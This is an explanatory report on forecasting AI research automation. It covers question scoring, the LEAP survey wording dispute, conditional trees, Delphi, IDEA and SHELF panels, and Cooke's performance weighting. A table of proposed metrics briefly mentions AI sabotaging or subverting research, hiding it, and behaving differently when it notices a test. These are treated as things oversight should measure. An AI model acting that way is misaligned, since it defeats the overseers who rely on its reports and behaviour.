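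Conditional forecasts are harder still to score, because the organisers must cancel the question if the condition is never met. The chance of cancellation also weakens the incentive to think carefully. For a forecast of P(R|B), the probability of research automation given some benchmark result, the average penalty for stating p instead of q is P(B) × (p − q)². If B has a 5% chance, an error of 0.3 adds an average penalty of only 0.0045. Organisers who want to test beliefs about P(R|B) should therefore choose a benchmark level that AI will probably reach soon, even if a higher level would be more interesting.

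### When the answer isn't a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into a different problem in the first wave of LEAP, in summer 2025. Its survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it would outcompete any human software engineer and finish years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. The institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

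Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that these figures were predicted shares of a vote. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 70% or a 90% chance of winning, so the share alone doesn't determine the chance. Similarly, two respondents who predicted that 30% of panellists would choose the slow scenario would both answer "30%", even if one was 51% sure of that prediction and the other was 99% sure.

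The two quantities can differ quite a lot. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. The average expected share is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

which is the best answer if the organisers score by squared error. If they score by absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 10%. So a respondent who believes the probability is 25% should say 30% or 10%, depending on the scoring rule, and someone who misread the question would say 25%.

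Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied to Bouchard that the wording was deliberate. Having people predict the panel's later judgment lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that is otherwise hard to settle. Murphy defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but agreed that the report should have said "best matches". The institute later corrected the text, and by early December 2025 it said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This fixed the description of the results, but nobody can tell how many respondents had given their own probability instead of predicting the panel's judgment.

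Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might have pushed answers upwards. Murphy answered that the scenario would still be the best match if progress were slower than it described, and that more options would have made the survey more tiring. Others had complained that the slow scenario had already come true. If readers can't agree whether a description fits the present, a panel in 2030 may well disagree too.

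A better version would ask for the probability that more than half of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. That event either happens or doesn't, so the Brier score applies, although the outcome still depends on the panel's opinion. The institute's later question about AGI has this form.

### Which events can close a gap

Even a well-written question may not reduce the disagreement between two experts. Suppose they disagree about the probability of research automation, R, and are waiting to see whether AI reaches a benchmark level, B.

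Consider first a case where they disagree only about whether AI will reach the level. Both put P(R|B) at 0.5 and P(R|not B) at 0.05, but one puts P(B) at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. Their probabilities for research automation are then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

If AI reaches the level, both experts move to 0.5. If it doesn't, both move to 0.05. The gap of 0.27 disappears either way.

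Now suppose that both experts give B the same probability, b, and disagree about what it means. Let d be the difference between their values for P(R|B), and e the difference between their values for P(R|not B). The gap between them today is

|b × d + (1 − b) × e|

and the gap they should expect after learning about B is

b × |d| + (1 − b) × |e|

If experts agree about how likely each possible result is, they can't expect the result to bring their probabilities closer together on average. The expected gap between their probabilities after the result can't be smaller than the gap before it, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values.

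The outcome might still happen to bring the two forecasters into agreement. Suppose both think there is a 0.5 probability that AI reaches the capability level. One gives research automation a probability of 0.6 whether or not AI reaches the level. The other gives it 0.6 if AI reaches the level and 0.2 if it doesn't, which is 0.4 overall, so they start 0.2 apart. They will agree completely if AI reaches the level and be 0.4 apart if it doesn't, so the average gap is still 0.2.

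Benchmarks are unlikely to settle the dispute about research automation. The median expert and superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey nearly agreed about METR's next time horizon. If two people agree about that number but disagree about what a long horizon implies, they should expect to disagree at least as much after METR publishes the result.

The two experts need a question about a later step on the path from the benchmark to research automation. Suppose both put the probability that AI reaches the benchmark level (B) at 0.9 and think research automation (R) is impossible without it, but they put P(R|B) at 0.41 and 0.14. Their overall probabilities of R are then about 0.37 and 0.13. If AI reaches the benchmark level, the gap between their probabilities grows from 0.24 to 0.27.

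But perhaps they disagree because of a later event, C, such as a controlled trial in which AI makes a company's researchers five times as productive. If AI reaches the benchmark level, one expert gives C a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Both give research automation a probability of 0.5 if C happens and 0.05 if it doesn't, which is how they arrived at 0.41 and 0.14. The result of the trial would bring them into full agreement. The experts should therefore look for events like C, which they would interpret in the same way but don't consider equally likely.

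All of this assumes that people change their minds as they said they would. Someone who promised to move to 0.5 after a striking trial result may find fault with the trial instead.

### Finding the questions

Conditional trees are a method for finding events that would change experts' minds. McCaslin and colleagues developed the method between May 2022 and October 2023 and tested it on a different question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The same steps would work with research automation as the final outcome.

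The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability for the final outcome, then thought of events that would raise that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030. The interviewee picked the best event, made it more specific and estimated the probability of the final outcome if that event occurred. The interviewer then asked for another event by a later date, assuming the earlier one had happened, and repeated this step to build a branching diagram, or tree. Interviewees could earn $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

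A separate team wrote the exact rules for resolving the interviewees' questions and ended up with 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, and members of the research team and their collaborators stood in for the experts. The researchers used these quick ratings to choose a shorter list, on which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts each answered three or six of the questions.

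The researchers ranked questions by their value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. For an event B and a final outcome U, it is

P(B) × D(B) + P(not B) × D(not B)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. D(B) measures how far the person's probability for U moves when they learn that B happened, and D(not B) measures how far it moves when they learn that B didn't happen. An event that would change someone's mind completely has little value if it almost certainly won't happen. The researchers divided the result by the most the person could learn, which is what the person would gain from being told whether U happens. In the earlier example, where the experts agreed about what the benchmark meant, the benchmark would be worth about 12% of this maximum to the first expert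 and 27% to the second.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, applies to pairs of people. It is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer, so a negative value means they should expect to end up further apart. If they give B different probabilities, the calculation uses a compromise based on the geometric mean of their odds (for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the compromise is 0.5). The measure uses the same divergence instead of the simple gap, but the earlier result still holds, so the value can't be positive when both people give B the same probability.

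Superforecasters found the new questions more informative than popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones had nine times the value of information on average (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, the platform questions were fairly easy to beat because platforms don't choose questions for their value of information. The new questions' values were also small. The best question, about AI accidentally killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond effectively, had 6.3% of the maximum value for the superforecasters. The second-best, at 3.6%, got most of its value from one person who thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening but would make extinction a hundred times more likely.

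One result from the survey closely resembles the dispute about research automation. On an existing question about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, the superforecasters gave a probability of about 53% and the experts gave 60%. The superforecasters said that a "yes" would barely change their estimate of the extinction risk, which averaged 0.25%. The experts said that it would multiply theirs, which averaged 17%, by about 1.4. Because the two groups disagreed about how the event would affect the extinction risk, learning the answer would probably leave them about as far apart as before. Only four experts answered this question, so the figures are very rough.

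The whole study relied on small samples, and none of the differences between individual questions within either group was statistically significant. One question that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings was the experts' second most valuable question for 2030. The superforecasters also struggled at first to give consistent conditional forecasts. Some of their answers implied that the event and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all.

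Nobody yet knows whether people will update as they predicted, because most of the questions won't resolve until 2030 or later. Research automation would be a better test, because some of the relevant events could happen within a year or two. The interviews could also be shorter. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, since the full process took a lot of work.

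### What the questions could be about

Experts also need something to measure. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking research automation and its effects. Any of them could be the basis for a forecast question, but each has weaknesses that could make the answer misleading.

| Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | The tasks leave out much of real research, and models may have seen the answers in training |
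| Trials comparing AI alone, people alone and people with AI | They cost a lot, and results depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks |
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that a company's oversight catches | It doesn't show whether AI would attempt sabotage without instructions |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Models may notice that they are in a test and behave differently |
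| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | It doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement |
| Staff reports of how much AI helps them | People misjudge their own productivity and stop counting tasks they no longer do |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may play it down, and the decisions may be bad ones |
| How researchers spend their time | Software misses thinking away from the screen, and company priorities also change how people work |
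| Defects in AI-produced work | People disagree about what counts as a defect, and some defects go unnoticed |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | A misunderstanding can look like sabotage, and successful concealment lowers the count |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Hiring also depends on funding, and AI may make people more valuable until it can replace them |
| Division of computing power among activities | Customer demand and more efficient software also change it |
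| Computing as a share of research spending | Larger training runs and higher chip prices also raise it |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Staff may not follow the written rules |

Five of these metrics (the sabotage and misalignment tests, AI's role in decisions, defects, and subversion incidents) mainly concern whether people can still oversee the research. They matter for safety, but they would do little to settle a dispute about speed.

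Computing's share of research spending can be a misleading sign of automation, because it can rise even when AI does no more of the research than before. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $8 billion on computing, or 80% of the total. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89%. Chan and colleagues suggest also looking at how the company divides its computing power. If much more of it goes to running AI agents inside the company, automation becomes a better explanation for the increase.

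Requiring several such conditions at once reduces false alarms, but it also makes a "yes" less likely, and people learn little from a question whose answer they already know. McCaslin and colleagues' question writers sometimes dropped conditions for this reason.

Staff reports are easy to collect, but they are a poor test when experts disagree about how far to trust them. A sceptic can accept that researchers feel three times as productive and still doubt that they are. Controlled trials are more promising, because both sides could agree beforehand on what a large effect would mean. They would also have to agree on the tasks, since AI does better on tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check, and each side might want tasks that suit its own view.

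Most of the data belongs to the companies. Chan and colleagues consider data on how companies divide their computing power especially sensitive, and they warn that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. They suggest confidential reporting to governments, publication of industry totals, and outside checks on companies' figures. Outsiders can already roughly estimate headcount and computing use from public information. Until companies commit to publishing more, a question that depends on internal figures needs a fallback source, or the organisers may have to cancel it.

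Timing is a harder problem because most of these metrics record automation after it has happened, and under Amdahl's law they needn't change in step with the pace of progress. If AI took over the last task still done by people, progress could speed up dramatically with hardly any change in the automation figures. Forecasters could guard against this by pairing each question about automation with one about the pace of progress over the same period, such as how quickly the computing power needed for a given score is falling. A sharp rise in automation with no change in pace would favor the experts who expect bottlenecks.

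## Do Delphi panels and similar methods bring experts to agree, and does agreement mean accuracy?

Experts give different answers even to a well-written forecast question, so the organisers need a way to combine them. If they average the answers, a person who misread the question has as much influence as everyone else, and if they hold an ordinary meeting, the most senior or talkative person may decide the result. Structured elicitation tries to avoid both problems with a fixed procedure in which experts give numerical estimates, learn something about one another's views and can then revise their estimates.

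Delphi panels and similar methods usually bring experts closer to agreement, and the experts' combined estimate usually becomes somewhat more accurate. But a panel can also converge on a wrong answer, or become more accurate while its members still disagree.

### Three procedures

The RAND Corporation designed the Delphi technique in the 1950s to get better forecasts than experts would produce in a meeting. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version. The experts first suggest which issues matter. A facilitator turns their suggestions into a questionnaire, and each expert answers it privately with numbers. The facilitator sends everyone the median answer and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers, and may ask anyone outside that range to explain why. Nobody learns who gave which answer. The experts revise their estimates,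 and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. The mean or median of the last round is the forecast. Most experiments have used a simpler version that skips the open first round and often reports back only the averages.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows more discussion. Each expert studies the question alone and answers privately. The facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, the experts discuss them online or in person, and everyone gives a second private estimate. The organisers then combine the second estimates mathematically. For a quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the true value lies between the two bounds. Experts give the bounds first so that they don't settle on a best guess and then adjust too little from it. IDEA doesn't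 seek consensus, and the organisers can report whatever disagreement remains (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*).

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, seeks consensus. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes its steps. The experts declare their expertise, their evidence and any interest in the outcome. Each privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles, and the facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's numbers. The group then compares the distributions, discusses them and agrees on one. Since the experts may never fully agree, the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing all their evidence and hearing the discussion. An expert can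 therefore accept the group's distribution while privately believing something else.

### One estimate through two rounds

Suppose five experts use IDEA to answer a question about what a benchmark score implies. When an AI first reaches a 50% time horizon of one working month on METR's tasks, what uplift will a controlled trial find among an AI company's researchers? (An uplift of 1 means no effect.)

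The experts choose different confidence levels, so the organisers can't compare their intervals directly. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, rescaled every interval to 80% with a simple rule:

new bound = best guess + (old bound − best guess) × 80 / c

where c is the expert's confidence in per cent. In the made-up panel below, Carla is only 50% confident that the uplift will be between 2 and 5, and her best guess is 3. The rule stretches both sides of her interval by a factor of 1.6, so it runs from 1.4 to 6.2.

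| Expert | Round 1: low, best, high | Confidence | Round 1 at 80% | Round 2 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.2, 1.5, 2.1 | 60% | 1.1, 1.5, 2.3 | 1.1, 1.5, 2.3 |
| Ben | 1.5, 2, 3 | 80% | 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5, 2, 4 |
| Carla | 2, 3, 5 | 50% | 1.4, 3, 6.2 | 1.4, 3, 6.2 |
| David | 3.5, 5, 8 | 60% | 3, 5, 9 | 2, 4, 8 |
| Emma | 10, 20, 40 | 80% | 10, 20, 40 | 3, 6, 10 |
| Average | | | 3.4, 6.3, 12.1 | 1.8, 3.3, 6.1 |

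Letting people choose a confidence level and then changing it reduced overconfidence in an earlier experiment that Hemming and colleagues cite. Stretching the interval is only a convention, and it can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of animals, which the organisers cut off. The organisers tell experts to correct the rescaled interval in the second round if it doesn't match what they believe.

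In the discussion, Emma says that AI will make coding 20 times faster. The others point out that the trial measures everything researchers do, and she lowers her estimate to 6. Anna argues that researchers will still have to wait for experiments to run, which persuades David to lower his estimate from 5 to 4. Ben raises his upper bound, and Anna and Carla change nothing.

The experts now agree more closely, with best guesses that run from 1.5 to 6 instead of from 1.5 to 20, but only the trial can show whether their forecast has improved. If the trial finds an uplift of 2, the error of the average best guess falls from 4.3 to 1.3, and the average interval now contains the result, which it missed before. If the trial finds an uplift of 8, the error grows from 1.7 to 4.7, and the average interval now misses the result, which it contained before.

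Experts are well calibrated if about 80% of these intervals contain the truth. They could reduce their errors and still become worse calibrated if they narrowed their intervals too much.

A simple identity shows how agreement and error are related:

(average − truth)² = mean of (estimate − truth)² − mean of (estimate − average)²

The last term measures the spread of the estimates. If the uplift in the trial turns out to be 2, the second-round best guesses have a mean squared error of 4.25 and a spread of 2.56, so the squared error of their average is 1.69. If all five experts then adopted the average, 3.3, as their own estimate, their mean squared error would fall from 4.25 to 1.69 and the spread would fall to zero, but the panel's average forecast would still be 3.3. People in an experiment can therefore become more accurate individually after seeing one another's answers, even though their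 average is no more accurate than before.

Averaging the bounds can hide disagreement. If one expert is 80% sure that the uplift will be between 1 and 2, and another is 80% sure that it will be between 9 and 10, the average interval is 5 to 6. Neither expert thinks that range likely, yet it is as narrow as the intervals they gave. Organisers can instead average the experts' probability distributions, which in this example would put about half of the probability near each expert's answer.

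The procedure changes if the organisers ask for a probability, such as the chance that an AI with a one-month horizon will automate AI research. Experts then give a low, a high and a best probability without a confidence level, so the organisers don't rescale the bounds. Hanea and colleagues concede that the bounds have no clear meaning for an event that can happen only once, and ask for them mainly to make experts think harder about the best estimate.

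### The experimental record

Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi's final answers with a plain average of separate or first-round estimates. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and not substantially different in two. But only five of the 12 reported significant improvements, and two of those may have analysed the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better on most but not all questions, by a margin that could be due to chance, or only under some conditions. Delphi also beat ordinary meetings in five studies and lost in one, with a few ties and mixed results. Rowe and Wright recommend Delphi but note that the gains do not always justify the time and expense.

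Hemming and colleagues' test of IDEA is more informative because it measured error, calibration and interval width separately. In 2016 they asked 76 people 14 questions about future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. Thirteen of the questions could be scored. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups, and 58 people stayed for the second round.

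| Median of the eight groups | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error (0 is perfect, about 0.3 is the maximum) | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Share of 80% intervals that contained the truth | 69% | 77% |
| Width of intervals, as a share of the full range of answers | 20% | 20% |

The groups became slightly more accurate and better calibrated without giving narrower intervals. But the improvement in calibration was only one more correct interval out of 13. This could easily be luck, since even a perfectly calibrated group would often score one or two above or below its expected 10.4. Some of the participants' improvement in accuracy also seems to have come from moving towards one another. When individuals changed a best guess, they typically got closer to the truth about 67% of the time, compared with only 52% for the group averages.

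The largest improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant confused the number of starfish per survey tow with the percentage of coral cover and estimated 60, then changed the answer during the discussion to 0.6, which was much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested IDEA on probabilities in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. Five groups of five people, mostly psychology graduate students and early-career researchers, estimated the chance that each of 25 published findings had held up when other scientists repeated the study. After discussion, 254 individual judgments were closer to the truth, 121 were further away and 250 were unchanged. The improved judgments moved by 13 percentage points on average and the worsened ones by 11, so the net gain was about 3 points per judgment. The participants'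 average Brier score fell by 0.03, a clear but small improvement. Since these are individual scores, some of the gain may again have come from people moving towards the group's average.

IDEA's longest test was a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions about world events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan by April 2013. After discussion, most of those who answered at least four questions had better Brier scores, and most gave narrower intervals.

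The evidence on SHELF is much thinner. Williams and colleagues asked three neurology specialists ten questions about motor neurone disease to which the organisers knew the answers. The specialists answered alone and then agreed on a distribution for each question. SHELF's medians had a squared-error score of 18.8, against 26.6 for an equal-weight average of the separate answers and 24.7 for the best individual. An average weighted by the experts' past performance did better, at 14.7. SHELF came out ahead on two other measures, which score the whole distribution.

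The comparison favored SHELF because the group had already seen the questions once and had a facilitator to clear up confusion. One specialist had given very different answers to the four questions that asked for a number of patients per 100,000, possibly because the scale was unfamiliar, and this hurt the simple average. SHELF's distributions were also narrower than the averages, and Williams and colleagues couldn't tell whether the group knew more or was overconfident. They didn't test Delphi or IDEA, so the experiment can't show whether agreeing on a distribution works better than discussing the question and then estimating separately.

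### How a panel can converge without learning

In the 1970s, Sackman's *Delphi Critique* charged that the technique produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Anonymity addresses part of this charge, because people can't defer to a famous colleague if they don't know which estimate is hers, and they can change their own without embarrassment. But a facilitator who sends out only the median still tells them what the majority thinks. Someone who moves towards it may have learned something from the others' estimates or may just be uncomfortable disagreeing, and the revised estimate looks the same either way.

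Written reasons help to distinguish learning from conformity. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants the group's averages, some the other participants' reasons, and some no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but only their changes tended to improve accuracy. Large changes in a panel's forecasts may therefore reflect less learning than small ones. Rowe and Wright recommend asking everyone for reasons, not just those with extreme estimates, because people may make the same forecast for different reasons.

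Even when accuracy improves, feedback may not be the cause. In some experiments, people who just answered the same questions again did as well as or better than Delphi panels that saw the group's averages. Hemming and colleagues had no such comparison group, so their participants may have improved just by reconsidering their answers.

One theory of why feedback sometimes helps is that people who know more keep their position while the others move towards the average, which shifts the average towards the better-informed. Rowe and Wright found some support for this, since their more accurate participants moved less. Another theory is that the least confident people move most. If so, the panel improves only when its more confident members also know more, and a confident expert who is wrong will pull the others away from the right answer.

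A panel's estimates can also converge because people leave. If Emma had dropped out after the first round, the best guesses would have ranged from 1.5 to 5 and their average would have fallen from 6.3 to 2.9, without anyone changing an estimate. Organisers should compare the rounds using only the people who completed both. In the reef study, the 18 who left had been about as accurate as those who stayed, so their departure probably didn't distort the results. On a panel about AI, the people who leave might be company researchers with little time, whose views may differ from those of the people who stay.

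Discussion doesn't always produce much conformity. The reef participants typically changed only three of their 13 best guesses, and Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink. Hanea and colleagues report that in the tournament data, answers were about as strongly correlated between groups as within them, so people who had talked to one another did not give unusually similar answers.

### When an average beats a consensus

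A panel's average will improve if discussion mostly corrects mistakes, but it may get worse if discussion mostly persuades people to give up independent information, because their errors no longer cancel out. Rowe and Wright advise against extra rounds when experts have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts, since more rounds would only force a consensus.

An average of diverse views works best when the experts make different mistakes. Suppose the experts are equally accurate and don't lean too high or too low overall. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, the expected squared error for the average of n experts, as a fraction of one expert's, is

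r + (1 − r) / n

If experts' errors are independent, averaging five estimates removes 80% of the squared error. But Williams and colleagues cite an analysis in which 93% of elicitation studies had correlations of 0.67 or higher between experts. At a correlation of 0.67, averaging five experts removes only 26%, and averaging 58 removes 32%. This may be why the average of all 58 reef participants was no more accurate than the average of a typical group of five to nine. For a panel on research automation, adding a few people with different evidence would probably help more than adding dozens who have read the same forecasts.

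No method of averaging forecasts can remove an error that all the experts share. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier project in which experts predicted whether five cancer experiments would give significant results when repeated. The experts expected a significant result in 73% of their forecasts, but none of the five repeated experiments produced one.

A consensus can also hide a disagreement that decision-makers need to know about. In Williams and colleagues' study, the specialists gave three different distributions for how often a new test would detect the disease in patients whom the standard test had missed twice. The equal-weight average of these distributions was broad, but the group agreed on a narrower one with a single peak. Williams and colleagues see this as an advantage of SHELF, because a distribution with several peaks may have no sensible medical interpretation. For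 research automation, a distribution with two peaks could be more accurate. If half a panel expects an uplift of about 1.5 and the other half about 10, because they disagree about whether experiments will hold up progress, a consensus estimate of around 5 might describe the least likely outcome. A company would do better to plan for both possibilities.

### Unprecedented events

Most of this evidence comes from questions that are much easier to check than forecasts of research automation. Many Delphi experiments asked students for facts from an almanac, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter. In one study that Rowe and Wright describe, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. But nobody is yet an expert on what happens after AI takes over AI research, so even a panel of people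 who know a great deal about today's models may become less accurate over the rounds.

Two other results in Rowe and Wright's review are discouraging. In one study, Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen. In another, it did better than face-to-face groups on almanac questions but worse on forecasts, although the forecasts may have been harder. These are single experiments, but the first is relevant to the dispute about AI because experts disagree about whether a long time horizon leads to research automation at all, as well as about the date.

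Participants in the IDEA experiments judged real uncertainties, but they had precedents to work from. Some of the reef participants extended past trends in a straight line, and Hemming and colleagues question how well expert judgment would do if conditions departed sharply from earlier data. A feedback loop in AI research would be such a departure. The tournament's questions about political events are a closer match, but they usually resolved within a year. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use IDEA to estimate risks from AI and acknowledge that such estimates are hard to check because data on actual harm are scarce.

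Correcting misunderstandings should still work, because it doesn't depend on precedent. Even if no AI had ever automated anything, Emma could discover that she had answered a question about coding. This could help a lot in a field where people confuse an automated coder with a superhuman one. A round of discussion might also have shown which LEAP panellists had given their own probability of rapid progress instead of predicting the panel's vote.

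Calibration is much harder to carry over to AI. A panel whose intervals contained the true value 77% of the time on questions about starfish and water temperature might do far worse there, and a single outcome wouldn't show whether it had. The panel's written reasons may be easier to test than its numbers. For example, David lowered his estimate because he came to believe researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and a company could check that within months.

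## Should experts with better track records count for more?

Delphi and IDEA panels usually give every expert's final estimate the same weight, which wastes information if some experts are reliably better than others at judging how much they know. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test experts for this. He called it the Classical Model because it uses hypothesis testing from classical statistics.

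In the Classical Model, experts answer two sets of questions. The target questions are those the organisers care about and can't yet answer. The seed questions come from the same field, but the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first number, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. Everyone agrees beforehand that performance on the seed questions will decide how much each expert's answers to the target questions count.

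### Scoring the experts

The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into these bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s be the proportions that actually fell into each bin over N seed questions. The gap between them is

I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s / p)

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. The gap is zero when s equals p. If the questions are independent and the expert's probabilities are right, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value of this test, or the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.

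Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. One true value falls below Farah's 5th percentile, four fall in her second bin, five in her third and none in her fourth. Her test statistic is

20 × (0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)) ≈ 1.5

which gives a p-value of 0.68. George and Helen do worse. Four true values fall outside George's 90% intervals and eight fall outside Helen's, when each should expect about one.

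| Expert | True values in the four bins | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 82% |
| George | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 18% |
| Helen | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 2.5 | 0.000013 | 0.002% |

The information score (the values here are made up) rewards narrow answers. For each question, the organisers take the smallest range that includes every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extend it by 10% at each end. If r is the share of this range that each of the expert's bins covers, the score is

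Σ p ln(p / r)

averaged over the questions. An expert whose bins are no more concentrated than a uniform distribution over the range scores zero. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give examples on a range from 0 to 100. Percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, so halving the interval roughly doubles the score. But 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, because nearly half of the probability lies between 15 and 17. The score takes no account of whether the answer was right.

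An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Calibration has much more effect on the weight, because calibration scores within a panel differ by factors of thousands or more. Information scores typically differ by less than a factor of three, according to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*. Helen would need an information score of about 29,000 to match George's weight, but the highest among the 322 experts whom Hanea and Nane examined was 3.81.

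Experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off also get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the organisers try each expert's calibration score in turn, combine the experts who remain, and score the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the combination the highest product. Here they would compare using all three experts, only Farah and George, and only Farah. If Farah alone scored best, George's weight would fall from 18% to zero. For the target questions, the organisers then take the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

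Ten questions can only reveal large differences in calibration. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, two experts give identical intervals, with one true value in each tail. For the first expert, the true values fall into the four bins in the pattern 1, 4, 4, 1, which earns a calibration score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. The second expert gives the same answers except for four medians, which are exactly right. A value equal to the median counts in the lower bin, so her pattern is 1, 6, 2, 1 and her score is 0.39. Hanea and Nane conclude that no one should infer much from such a difference, but the weighting formula would still give the expert with the four exact medians about half as much influence.

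### How well the weights have worked

Cooke and his colleagues have built an unusually large record of expert judgments. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, collected 45 panels with 521 experts, on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanoes and banking. Most individual experts were poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of the 322 experts in their sample of early studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 further studies between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate.

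Averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights fixes much of this. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, list the scores for those 33 studies, and the equal-weight average fell below 0.05 in only one. The case for performance weights is therefore that they improve an already fairly well-calibrated average, mostly by narrowing it.

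Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, typically by a factor of more than three. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, count 76 wins for performance weights in 78 studies over both periods. But these comparisons are in-sample. The studies used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, so the weights should do well.

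Weights should ideally be tested on the target questions, but few of those are ever answered, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised the issue and left out one question at a time. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, used the same technique on 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two.

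Cooke replied that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of heads and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their average is 0.5. If one of the tails is left out, the expert who expected heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the weighted probability of tails falls to 0.32. That average is then tested on the missing toss, which was tails. Leaving out one of the heads likewise lowers the weighted probability of heads to 0.32. Leaving out a question always shifts weight towards the experts who got it wrong. The bias is real, but the example doesn't show how large it was in Clemen's 14 studies.

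Tests that hold back more questions have favoured performance weights:

| Test | Studies | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen: leave out one question at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Cooke: each half of the questions predicts the other | 13 | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Colson and Cooke: 80% of the questions set the weights | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi: 80% again, with newer studies added | 49 | 42 |

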